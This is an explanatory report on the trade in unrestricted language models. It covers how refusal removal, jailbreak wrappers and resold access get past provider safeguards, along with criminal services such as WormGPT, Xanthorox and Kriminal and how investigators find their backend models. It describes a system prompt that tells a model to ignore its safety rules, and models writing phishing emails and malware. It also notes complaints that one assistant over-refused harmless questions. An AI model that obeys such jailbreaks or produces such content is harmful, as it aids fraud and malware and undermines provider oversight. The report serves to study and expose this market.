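# The trade in unrestricted language models and what it shows about refusal training

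## What is an unrestricted language model, and what restricts the others?

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. The assistants most people know, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, run on such models and refuse some requests. The security research group Cisco Talos notes that ChatGPT gives a short apology when asked for a phishing email, a message that pretends to come from a bank or an employer to trick its reader. An unrestricted language model is one offered to users with its refusals removed, suppressed or never trained in. Its makers usually call it "uncensored". Hobbyists publish many of these models as free files, companies charge for access to others, and a few sellers openly market theirs to criminals under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT.

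Refusals are one of several safeguards around a mainstream assistant, and different products in this trade bypass different safeguards.

### One request, five layers

A mainstream hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet. Anthropic lists phishing messages that deliver malware among the prohibited uses of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. If someone asks a hosted model for such a message, the request meets roughly five layers of restriction, though their order varies and some work at the same time.

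The first restriction a customer meets is usually the account, for which the provider may require only an email address and a payment card, or much more. Anyone can use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, a less restricted version of the same underlying model, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Under this arrangement, called vetted access, a provider supplies a less restricted model to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. The provider learns far less from an ordinary account. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals away from its two newest models, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying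 Fable 5* (2026). Account checks run on the provider's servers, so they do not apply to a person who downloads a model's weights.

The next restriction is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a service adds before the user's message. The provider or the company whose app the user has opened writes it, and can use it to set out the service's purpose and the subjects to avoid. It is ordinary text, and Anthropic publishes its own system prompts and does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them. Whoever runs a model writes the system prompt, so someone who downloads the weights can write a new one or leave it out.

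A safety filter is a separate system, usually a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Fable 5 launched with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was notified, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Because filters go by subject, the phishing message with malware falls under the cybersecurity filters, but a plain scam email does not, and Anthropic leaves it to other safeguards. The provider also decides how cautious a filter is, and Anthropic accepted that Fable 5's filters would flag many harmless requests. Filters still miss some of what they are meant to catch, and they too stay with the provider.

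If a request reaches the model, the next restriction is refusal training. After the main training run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, the developer trains it further to decline harmful requests. In one common method, people rate the model's answers and the developer then trains the model on those ratings (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). This further training changes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model outputs. The developer controls this layer until the model is released. It is the only one of the five layers that is part of the weights, so every copy of the weights includes it, and anyone who has a copy can change it.

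A jailbreak is a way of wording or arranging requests that gets a model to answer what its training taught it to refuse. It leaves the weights unchanged, so the provider can look for a fix, whereas a change to the weights is permanent. Sokhansanj (2025) stresses this distinction in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, and much confusion in press coverage comes from missing it. Companies often use the word more loosely, to include getting past their filters. On a well-defended hosted model, an attacker has to get past both the filters and the refusal training.

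The last layer is monitoring, which happens after the model has answered. Providers search their records for patterns of misuse that no single message would reveal, and they can close the accounts involved. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, Anthropic requires that all traffic, including that of business customers, be kept for 30 days, largely for this purpose. Providers can't monitor a copy of a model running on a user's own machine, because the traffic doesn't pass through their computers.

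Bengio and colleagues call the stacking of safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring "defence in depth", and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards in the same terms. A user cannot easily tell which layer caused a refusal. The biosecurity group SecureBio (2026) gives an example in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*. Before release, OpenAI gave the group several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards switched on. On a set of requests about evading biological screening, every variant with the full production safeguards refused, but an early variant with the filters off rarely did. The filters had caused nearly all the refusals, though an ordinary customer would have seen only that the model declined. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test.

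### Hosted and open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Its developer may publish a suggested system prompt or a filter as a separate download, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use either.

Updating works differently for the two kinds because of where the files are. When the operator of a hosted model replaces the weights or adds a filter, every user gets the change with the next request, and nobody can stay on the old version. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, withdrew it on June 12 after the government's order, and brought it back on July 1. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers of a way past the safeguards. The restored model has a new filter that blocks that method in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding.

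By contrast, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, after it began serving the model on July 16, according to *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026). Moonshot can still change the version on its own servers, take down the download page or publish a more cautious successor. None of this affects copies that people have already downloaded, because those copies run without contacting Moonshot and their owners don't have to accept updates.

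A model can be both hosted and open-weight, as Kimi K3 is. A closed model's weights never leave the provider's control, but other companies can also host an open-weight model, with whatever filters and account checks they like, or none.

So a downloaded model's safeguards are essentially its trained refusals, and these have proved weak. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit security research group, tested 21 leading open-weight models and found that all could be modified to bypass their protections. This work once took time and deep expertise, but it became much more accessible within a few months, according to a public-radio report carried by WYSU (2026).

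### Four products that look alike

An advertisement for "uncensored AI" may refer to any of four things.

One kind of unrestricted model is an open-weight model after refusal removal, which means any change to a model's weights that makes it stop declining requests. When such a model runs on the user's own computer, none of the five layers restricts it. Hadley, who directs the counter-terrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism, points out that there is no account, no logging, no filter, and no provider who could withdraw access. Removal is not always complete. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models on unsafe requests and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. A seller can also host such a model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes how Venice.ai, a commercial service, commissioned one built on a model from the French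 company Mistral and charges developers by use. The original developer cannot see the customers of such a service, but the seller runs the computers and could add its own accounts, filters and logs.

A wrapper is a service with its own name and checkout that passes requests to someone else's model, known as the backend model. Some wrappers add a jailbreak to each customer's message and send the result to a mainstream hosted model through the seller's own account. The refusals are still in that model's weights, so the product works only as long as the jailbreak does. The provider also still checks the traffic with its filters and records it. A wrapper can avoid the need for a jailbreak by using a backend model that does not refuse. For example, 10a Labs found at least one WormGPT clone among the public software projects that use Venice's service or its commissioned model.

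Other models never had many refusals, either because the developer published a version from before refusal training or because it trained the model only lightly to refuse. Hadley reports that British and American government evaluators tested the ordinary version of Kimi K3, as hosted by its developer, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. Such models differ from mainstream assistants in degree, since the unmodified models in Sokhansanj's test also answered about a fifth of the unsafe requests.

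An access reseller sells access to a provider's hosted models without the provider's permission, to people who cannot or would rather not open an account themselves. The buyer gets the normal model with its usual refusals and filters, so resold access, unlike the other cases, is not strictly speaking an unrestricted model. The buyer avoids only the account check, but monitoring also becomes harder because many buyers' traffic may arrive under one name.

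The table shows which of the provider's layers of restriction each product lets a customer avoid. The entries for open-weight models apply when users run the models on their own machines.

| Product | Account checks | System prompt | Filters | Trained refusals | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model with refusals removed | Escaped | Escaped | Escaped | Mostly escaped | Escaped |
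| Wrapper that jailbreaks a hosted model | Escaped by the customer; the seller holds the account | Seller writes its own | Escaped only if the jailbreak gets past them too | Escaped while the jailbreak works | Still applies, to the seller's account |
| Open-weight model released with few refusals | Escaped | Escaped | Escaped | Few to escape | Escaped |
| Resold access to an ordinary model | Escaped by the customer; the reseller holds the account | Depends on the kind of access | Still apply | Still apply | Still applies, to the reseller's account |

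Published accounts often sort the trade differently. Cisco Talos divides what criminals use into uncensored models, models designed by criminals, and jailbroken mainstream models, with no category for resold access. The second category also relies on what sellers say about themselves, and a product with a criminal name could be any of the four types or might not exist.

### What the evidence is worth

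A model advertised as unrestricted may not exist at all. The seller of FraudGPT advertised more than twenty features, from writing malicious code to checking stolen card numbers. When Cisco Talos tried to get access, the seller eventually supplied a username and password that did not work, then asked for cryptocurrency to pay for a "crack" of the product's own login page. Other would-be customers had lost money the same way. Such an advertisement is decent evidence that somebody expects demand, but very weak evidence that a product exists, let alone works as promised, and buyers in this market have few ways to complain.

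Security firms' reports deserve more weight, because their researchers try to buy the products, look at the code and trace the accounts. But these firms sell protection against the threats they describe, and they tend to publish striking cases without saying how many dull ones they left out. Some do explain their methods and limits. 10a Labs, which searched two large public platforms, says that an AI model sorted the results in a single pass, that no human checked a sample, and that it did not measure how often the sorting was wrong. Its counts of files are therefore more reliable than its judgement that a quarter of the applications were explicitly malicious.

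Academic measurements are the strongest of the three at showing what a given model does with a harmful request, because the researcher runs the model, compares it with the unmodified original and publishes the method. They are weaker on the size of the trade, partly because researchers start by using makers' own labels to find models. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) built their reference set of uncensored models from a directory's listing and from models tagged "Uncensored", then checked the descriptions. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", a label many models carry for innocent reasons. His download figures also don't measure the number of users, since one person may download the same model many times.

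Most of these studies report a refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines, or a compliance rate, the share it fulfills. Both rates depend on how answers are scored, which models are included and how requests are worded. Hadley's pilot benchmark graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models on requests related to terrorism, and 57% were full refusals. Another 15% warned the user about the danger but still supplied the content, so counting those warnings as refusals would raise the rate to 72%. The average also includes two models whose refusals someone had already removed. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason for a request changed from an intent to harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. Venice.ai reports a refusal rate of 2.2% for its commissioned model, but this is the company's own figure and cannot be compared with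 Sokhansanj's or Hadley's results without the same requests and scoring.

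## Who sells unrestricted models, and how do they make money?

Few sellers of unrestricted models appear to have trained their own. Most underground services repackage someone else's model, according to *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a market survey by the security company Rapid7. They usually charge a monthly fee. Companies that sell openly do much the same, but mostly charge by the amount of text processed.

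All of these sellers compete with free models. ThreatDown (2026), another security company, counted 22 million downloads in 30 days of models whose makers label them "uncensored" or something similar. Anyone who can install such a model needs no seller, so subscribers mostly pay for the convenience of a web page that works on any computer and a model that somebody else has chosen and keeps running. ReliaQuest reviewed dark-web forums and found that most criminals would rather misuse existing models than put money into dedicated criminal ones.

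### WormGPT

WormGPT went on sale in mid-2023 on HackForums, an English-language forum with a busy market in hacking tools. The journalist Brian Krebs traced it to a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer who had earlier sold data-stealing software there. The programmer told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had always run on GPT-J 6B, a free open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI that was small even for 2023. He also conceded that other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT could do the same things, and said WormGPT differed only in having a bigger data set behind it. The security firm SlashNext asked WormGPT for an email to trick an employee into paying a fake invoice and found the result very persuasive.

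Krebs reported that licences cost €500 to €5,000. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) recorded a monthly subscription price of €109. The programmer said that roughly 200 customers had paid by early August 2023, though he also said he wasn't doing it for the money.

By then he was trying to change the product's image. He told Krebs that he had blocked subjects such as ransomware, kidnapping and drug trafficking, and the WormGPT channel on the messaging app Telegram carried the message "We are uncensored, not blackhat!" (a blackhat is a criminal hacker). Yet in late July he was still assuring forum users that WormGPT would write malware nearly all antivirus programs would miss. He closed the service that August and blamed media pressure.

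### What the Malla study counted

Lin and colleagues use "Malla" to mean a malicious application built on a language model. They report 212 Mallas, but only 14 were commercial services.

To find the 14, the researchers gathered 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and searched them for 145 keywords. OpenAI's GPT-4 first filtered the results, then people checked what was left. They found 25 relevant advertisements from 11 sellers.

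The other 198 were public projects on Poe and FlowGPT, two websites where anyone can set up a chatbot by writing instructions for an existing model. A keyword search there found 749 candidates, and a classifier flagged 571 of them as suspicious. The researchers then asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails and scam web pages, making each request three times. They used a generous test, counting any project that gave at least one usable answer. The FlowGPT projects among the 198 averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary projects.

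The commercial sellers relied on ordinary internet companies. One service ran behind Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the web's traffic, and another ran on a server in Switzerland. Several storefronts used commercial web hosting or ready-made cryptocurrency checkouts. The seller of XXXGPT kept a demonstration copy on Poe from July 2023 to at least March 2024, which clearly broke the site's rules.

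Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. Most sellers preferred subscriptions, but a few charged a one-time fee, such as $10 for Evil-GPT. Products that only added a jailbreak to a mainstream model tended to cost less than those with a modified model, and sellers named the rivals they were undercutting. Lin and colleagues point out that even the most expensive subscription cost about half as much as a conventional computer worm on sale for $399. The comparison is loose, because the worm is finished malware and a subscription only helps the buyer write some.

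The study also identified two cryptocurrency addresses used by WormGPT, which received 84 payments between July 20 and September 12, 2023. It valued them at $28,325, or about $16,000 a month. That total is doubtful because the study's dollar amounts don't match its coin amounts. It values the Bitcoin part, 0.241 bitcoin, at $26,783, or about $111,000 per bitcoin, but Bitcoin traded at roughly $25,000 to $30,000 that summer. At the prices of the time, all the coins the study lists, including Ethereum, were worth only about $10,000 to $12,000.

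Neither total fits the programmer's account well. Eighty-four payments are too few for 200 customers, unless many paid another way, and even at €500 each, 200 licences would have brought in €100,000. Some payments may have bought nothing. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT and never received access, and other buyers reported the same problem on forums. The last payments also arrived after the August closure that Rapid7 reports, and the storefront was still online in June 2024. The traced income is therefore good evidence that people paid for something called WormGPT, but weaker evidence of how many used it.

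### Criminal subscriptions in 2025 and 2026

Xanthorox is at the expensive end of the current market. Its developer announced it in October 2024 and was advertising it on criminal forums by February 2025. Access through a web page costs $300 a month. A $2,500-a-year package adds further training of the model to the customer's needs, direct contact with the developer and round-the-clock support. The developer takes only cryptocurrency but otherwise operates fairly openly. He publishes video walkthroughs, answers email and says the product is for security research, and the terms of service forbid illegal use.

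In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo of the security company Trend Micro tested Xanthorox on tasks a criminal might want done. It wrote clear and effective malicious code, but it could not search the internet and lacked information about fairly recent software flaws, so it was little use for choosing a target or planning an attack. When the researchers reported their findings to Google, the company confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in breach of its rules, although the developer had claimed to run custom-built models on his own servers.

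MessiahGPT costs far less, with 50 free queries without registration and paid plans from $8 a month, according to *Weaponized AI* (2026) by the security company Trellix. Customers pay in cryptocurrency, with no identity check. The operator claims to have trained a large model from scratch on unfiltered material, including dark web archives. Trellix confirmed that the service was live but could not confirm what model it ran. The operator's claim is hard to believe because $8 subscriptions are unlikely to pay for the expertise and computing power needed to train a competitive model.

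Luciferus appeared in August 2026 on Exploit, a more serious criminal forum than HackForums. The security company Sophos examined it, and Markovic (2026) reported the results in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*. The forum advertisement lists three monthly plans, Inquisitor ($35), Archdevil ($55) and Prince of Darkness ($75), plus a private installation at a negotiated price. The seller's website lists different names and prices: Junior ($22), Middle ($34.75) and Pro ($47.14). Sophos did not explain the difference. Its researchers asked the Junior plan for a simple program to control someone else's computer remotely and received source code with an explanation in Russian, but they did not run the code. The seller claims to use a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, or weights, which Sophos could not verify. Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that the service runs on Qwen,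 an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Service | Price | Free use | Payment | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT (2023) | €109 a month; licences €500–5,000 | None | Cryptocurrency | Wrote a persuasive scam email; some buyers received nothing |
| Xanthorox | $300 a month; $2,500 a year | None reported | Cryptocurrency only | Writes usable malicious code; used Google's models |
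| MessiahGPT | From $8 a month | 50 queries | Cryptocurrency only | The service is live |
| Luciferus | $35–75 a month on the forum; $22–47.14 on its website | None reported | Not reported | Supplies source code for malware, which Sophos did not run |

A higher price doesn't reliably buy a better model. Xanthorox costs almost 14 times as much as the cheapest Luciferus plan, and both wrote malicious code on request, although nobody has compared them on the same tasks. Sellers also change their prices often. The seller of APEX AI, which is advertised as able to plan whole attacks, told buyers that the price of $100 a month was introductory and would go up. Rapid7 treats all such prices as indicative because fraud, rebranding and takedowns keep changing them.

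### Companies that sell in the open

Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, is a legal business that sells much the same thing. Its large model, launched in September 2026, is GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model a month earlier, so Abliteration.ai didn't have to pay for the main training run, which is normally the most expensive part of making a model.

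The company charges by the token, the word fragment that models read and write. On its *Pricing* page, $20 a month buys about 6.7 million tokens, and $50 buys about 16.7 million and faster service. Plans for organisations cost $600, $2,000 and $6,000 a month. Every plan works out at $3 per million tokens, so bigger customers get more text and more administrative tools but no discount.

The company's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists the intended customers as security testers, moderation teams, machine-learning researchers, defence contractors and firms that need artificial training data. A moderation team, for example, might want thousands of abusive messages to train a filter, and a mainstream model may refuse to write them. In SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, the company's co-founder says the service lets defenders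 work faster by imitating attackers.

The home page is also meant to attract people whom another model has just refused. The company embeds search-engine keywords in it, including "unfiltered ai chat" and "claude refused prompt alternative". Gizmodo notes that many customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 complained in June 2026 about refusals of harmless questions on cybersecurity and biology. Both frustrated programmers and people whom Fable 5 was right to refuse can use the company's service for $20 a month.

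Abliteration.ai's slogan is "Unrestricted. Not ungoverned." Its governance product, Policy Gateway, uses rules the customer writes to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request, and it logs the decision. The pricing page lists it with plans that cost $600 or more. Because customers write the rules, the gateway helps a company control its own staff and users but does little to stop a customer who intends harm.

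The seller does set some limits. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm. According to its page on the *abliterated-model*, the company by default keeps no prompts or answers, only operating records such as token counts and timestamps. This leaves it little with which to detect misuse afterward, and will appeal to customers with something to hide as well as those with confidential work.

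Venice.ai has a similar business, built around the Mistral model it commissioned. Both companies publish their models' refusal rates, and Venice.ai uses its 2.2% rate as a selling point. A mainstream developer would be alarmed if its model refused so few harmful requests.

Competition is pushing prices down. Abliteration.ai charged about $5 per million tokens in March 2026 and $3 by May, and in October it launched a cheaper version (Wright 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). The company now competes with AllModels, whose *Abliterated Model Router* offers GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model, both with their refusals removed, from several competing hosts. Customers can compare prices and switch automatically if one host fails. When several companies sell the same modified file, none of them can charge much more than the cost of running it.

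### Role-play and companionship

Some customers want a model that will flirt, play a character or write erotica. Mainstream assistants have often refused such requests, and some sellers cater to this demand. Abliteration.ai lists role-play in its site menu, alongside its documentation and prices. Xanthorox answers in the voice of a flirtatious woman and will talk about sex and violence without limits. Sancho and colleagues could not see how this helped with crime, and guessed that it might attract customers who were not criminals. One of the five models used by the public projects in the Malla study, Pygmalion-13B, came from hobbyists who build models for role-play.

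All this suggests that the demand is real, but not how large it is. Download counts can't establish that either, because the "roleplay" label on free models is too loose.

People who talk to a companion chatbot every evening have more reason to renew each month than someone who wants a single piece of malware, and they are less worried about the police. They are also expensive to serve, because a chat service normally sends the earlier conversation back to the model with every new message, and the seller pays to process all of it again.

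### What a small seller might earn

A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose that a seller rents an unrestricted model and charges customers a flat monthly fee. Three of the inputs come from the cases above:

- The subscription costs $35 a month, the cheapest Luciferus plan on the forum.
- The model costs $3 per million tokens, Abliteration.ai's rate in May 2026.
- The seller has 200 customers, the number that WormGPT's creator claimed.

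The remaining figures are guesses. Light use is one million tokens a month, or about 500 exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, and heavy use is ten million. Payment fees are 1% of sales, and the website and advertising cost $200 a month. The figure of 200 customers may be exaggerated, so the last column shows a seller with 20.

| Per month | 200 light users | 200 heavy users | 20 light users |
|---|---|---|---|
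| Subscriptions | $7,000 | $7,000 | $700 |
| Model use | −$600 | −$6,000 | −$60 |
| Payment fees | −$70 | −$70 | −$7 |
| Website and advertising | −$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Left for the seller | $6,130 | $730 | $433 |

A seller with 200 light users makes a decent living, while one with 20 has a hobby that covers its costs, not counting the seller's own time. Heavy use takes up most of the income even with 200 customers, and a $35 customer who uses about 11.5 million tokens a month yields no profit. At MessiahGPT's entry price of $8, the break-even point would be about 2.6 million tokens. This may be why some sellers charge by the message, as FreedomGPT did in 2023 at $10 for 100 messages.

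The model bill could also be much smaller. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models, advertises unlimited tokens for a flat $25 a month in *The Cheapest LLM API that scales with you*. The plan allows at most four connections at once, so a seller's 200 customers would often have to wait. A seller using a stolen account pays nothing for the model until someone closes it. Others pay full price. ThreatDown found that Kriminal, which sells criminals chatbot subscriptions at five price levels, buys its answers from mainstream AI companies and resells them.

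These sums are small by the standards of organised crime. WormGPT, the most famous name in the business, took in coins worth roughly $6,000 a month at 2023 prices, close to the $7,000 of sales in the example.

### Borrowed names and empty shops

After WormGPT closed, other sellers launched their own products under the same name, typically charging €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year, with private installations at €5,000, according to The Record's *"WormGPT" for sale on dark web in 2025*. Rapid7 reports that the modern versions share no code with the original and describes the name as a generic trademark for unrestricted AI.

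Sellers want the WormGPT name because newspapers around the world made it famous. A newcomer with an unknown product can benefit from that fame by using the name, and the original creator is unlikely to sue. Rapid7 finds that sellers also drop a brand to get around a takedown or to win back trust after a service has failed, and calls some of the smaller Telegram products "scam-of-the-month" services.

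Some sellers never had a product. Lin and colleagues tried to buy the products they studied. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but received nothing from the last two, although both sites promised to email access automatically once the payment cleared. When they asked the seller of DarkBERT what it could do, the seller became alarmed and refused to deal with them.

In the example above, supplying the model to light users costs only $600 out of $7,000, so a fraudster saves little money by not supplying it. The greater temptation is to avoid effort and risk. A fraudster has no software to maintain, no customers to support and no AI provider that might notice the traffic and close the account. He gives up renewals, but a seller who expects the brand to last two months would lose few of them.

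A seller who cheats his buyers also has little reputation to lose. WormGPT's seller had been on HackForums since January 2021, but most of his rivals had registered after February 2023 and seemed to be there mainly to promote their products. The account behind Luciferus was four months old when the advertisement appeared. Buyers can't easily learn from one another's losses, either. Lin and colleagues found complaints of fraud about WormGPT, FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD, but only on separate discussion pages, not on the sales listings where a new buyer would look. A cheated buyer can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment and is unlikely to call the police.

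Sellers who have a working product therefore need to prove it, usually with free samples. Three of the 14 services in the Malla study offered a trial copy, DarkGPT's current operators allow three free queries, and MessiahGPT allows 50. A sample shows that some model is answering, but the buyer still has to trust the seller about which one.

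## Which model actually answers the customer?

To find out which model a service uses, investigators can start with the code its website sends to every visitor, which sometimes includes the names of the seller's suppliers. They can also ask the chatbot, time its answers and count the tokens in them, or compare the wording of many answers with the output of known models. The best evidence comes from an AI provider that checks its records and confirms that the seller has been using its models, but a provider has done so publicly in only one of the cases below.

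The backend model determines which company can cut a service off and whose refusal training the service's answers reflect. For example, malware from a criminal chatbot counts against the refusal training of Grok, xAI's model family, only if Grok wrote it.

### Kriminal

Kriminal sells chatbot subscriptions to criminals from an ordinary website that appears in Google's search results. It promises "no filters, no guardrails", and on a cybercrime network it advertised itself as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". (An API lets one company's software send requests to another company's model.) In August 2026, ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* presented evidence that Kriminal was a jailbreak wrapped around another company's API.

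Every website sends some of its code to the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it. Kriminal's code included a list of three suppliers, each with a link to the page where the operators top up their credit. It lists xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats and longer automated tasks. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many different models, provides Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 for specialist work, and Tavily provides web searches. The billing links suggest the list belongs to the operators' own control panel, which somebody had packed into the same file as the public site.

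The operators had no obvious reason to plant such a list, since it contradicts their advertising. But Kriminal's server sends the requests to the model, and browser code can't show what happens on the server. An operator could change suppliers and leave the old list in place.

ThreatDown therefore questioned the chatbot as well. When the researchers told it to drop its Kriminal character, it said it was Grok 4, made by xAI. It also gave them its system prompt, which tells the model to ignore its safety rules, and named Tavily as its search supplier. The code names the same companies but lists only Grok 3 models. Kriminal may have upgraded without changing the list, or the chatbot may have got its own version wrong.

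ThreatDown treats the chatbot's answers as only suggestive, because operators can make such a service give any answer they like. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) gives more weight to the agreement between two separate methods. But the methods are not fully independent, because Kriminal's operators control both the website and the chatbot's instructions. Still, a seller who boasts of not depending on anyone else's model gains nothing by planting clues that he rents Grok, so the finding is probably right. xAI could settle the question from its own records, but SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that the companies had not said publicly whether they had acted against the accounts.

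The evidence that Kriminal uses Anthropic's Claude is weaker than the evidence for Grok. Kriminal's code offers Claude for analysing long documents, under the label CIPHER. But the list of suppliers with billing links doesn't include Anthropic, the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to Claude, and the chatbot confirmed only Grok's role. Kriminal might reach Claude through an intermediary or somebody else's account, or it might send the requests to a cheaper model and keep the difference. ThreatDown nevertheless treats the use of both models as established in its conclusion.

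Kriminal charges 10 cents for a single Grok message and 15 cents for a Claude message. Subscribers pay less, provided they use their whole allowance:

| Plan | Price per month | Messages per month | Price per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12.99 | About 200 | 6.5 cents |
| Operative | $34.99 | About 600 | 5.8 cents |
| Shadow Dev | $59.99 | About 1,200 | 5.0 cents |
| Ghost | $99 | About 1,800 | 5.5 cents |

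The most expensive plan costs more per message than the one below it, but adds four ready-made characters for jobs such as tracing money and building false identities. A customer on the cheapest plan who sends only 50 messages pays 26 cents for each. At $3 per million tokens, the rate in the earlier example of a small seller, an exchange of 2,000 tokens costs 0.6 cents. If Kriminal pays xAI a similar rate, it keeps most of what it charges.

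The site claims more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users. Nobody has verified these figures, and they are modest, at about eight messages per user.

### What a chatbot's answers about itself are worth

A language model can't inspect the computer it runs on, so any name it gives for itself comes from its training or from the system prompt. A model trained on another model's answers may give that model's name instead of its own, and a seller can write any name into the system prompt.

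*WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) relies mostly on this kind of evidence. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, got access to two products sold as WormGPT on the criminal site BreachForums, one advertised in October 2024 and the other in February 2025. Customers used both through Telegram. Each generated a phishing email for him and a program for collecting passwords from a Windows computer. He then used jailbreaks on both chatbots to find out which models they ran on.

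The chatbot advertised in February 2025 named Grok as its underlying model. It also gave a system prompt, and a few days later it gave a different one, in which the seller had apparently tried to stop such leaks. The seller may have noticed the problem and changed the prompt, or the chatbot may have been making up its instructions. When Sancho and colleagues tested Xanthorox, they retrieved its system prompt several times and got the same text, which would be less likely if the model were inventing it.

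The chatbot advertised in October 2024 had a more revealing system prompt. It told the model not to answer like the standard Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral, an instruction that would make little sense for a different model. The chatbot also described technical features of Mixtral, such as its use of two specialised sub-networks, or "experts", for each token. Simonovich took these details as further support and concluded with high confidence that the product ran on Mixtral. They are weaker evidence than the system prompt, because Mistral has published them and any model trained on text about Mixtral could repeat them. His suggestion that the seller had also trained the model on criminal material is even more speculative.

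Neither xAI nor Mistral replied to CyberScoop's questions for *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*. Even if Mistral had replied, it might not have known whether the tools used Mixtral, because the model is open-weight.

Xanthorox is the best-established case, because Google confirmed the backend. The chatbot had already repeatedly named Gemini Pro, and Gemini runs only on Google's computers, while Google's downloadable models are called Gemma. Sancho and colleagues also noticed that the system prompt, and apparently the model's extra training, served mainly to overcome refusals and give it a personality. A developer who had built his own model would have little need to jailbreak it. Google did not say which version the service used, but the researchers inferred an early Gemini Pro from the chatbot's stated limit on how much text it could handle at once.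 They also thought there might be several backends.

### Fingerprints and the CISPA audit

A statistical fingerprint can help identify the model behind a service without relying on what the seller or the chatbot claims. Researchers send a fixed set of questions to many known models and convert each model's answers into a list of numbers that captures patterns in its wording. They then send the same questions to the service and look for the known model whose numbers are closest to the service's.

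Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used this method to check access resellers, which sell ordinary models rather than unrestricted ones. The researchers, most of them at the German information security centre CISPA, wanted to know whether scientists who bought access this way got the models they named in their papers. They searched the code published with research papers and found 17 such services, used in 187 papers, many by authors in places such as China where American providers restrict access. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services.

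The team audited three of the services in depth and tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as sold by one service). Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed because their answers most resembled a model other than the one being sold. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from the official version.

The 11 failures are not all of the same kind:

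| Model on sale | Closest match | Failed endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which answers without reasoning at length first | 2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini or GPT-5 mini | The full-size GPT-4o or GPT-5 | 2 |
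| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier version of DeepSeek's chat model | 1 |

Only six of the failures, those in the first four rows, look like clear downgrades. A seller gains nothing by sending a customer the full-size GPT-5 in place of the cheaper mini version, so those cases are more likely to be careless routing or a fingerprinting error between two closely related models.

Some of the downgrades would be profitable and hard to notice. One reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, but its answers looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download for free. When the team tested Qwen2.5-7B separately, it got 42.9% of a set of difficult science questions right, close to the real GPT-4o mini's 44.6%. On competition mathematics, it scored only 3.3%, compared with 14.4% for GPT-4o mini. A customer who never asked for anything that hard might not suspect a substitution.

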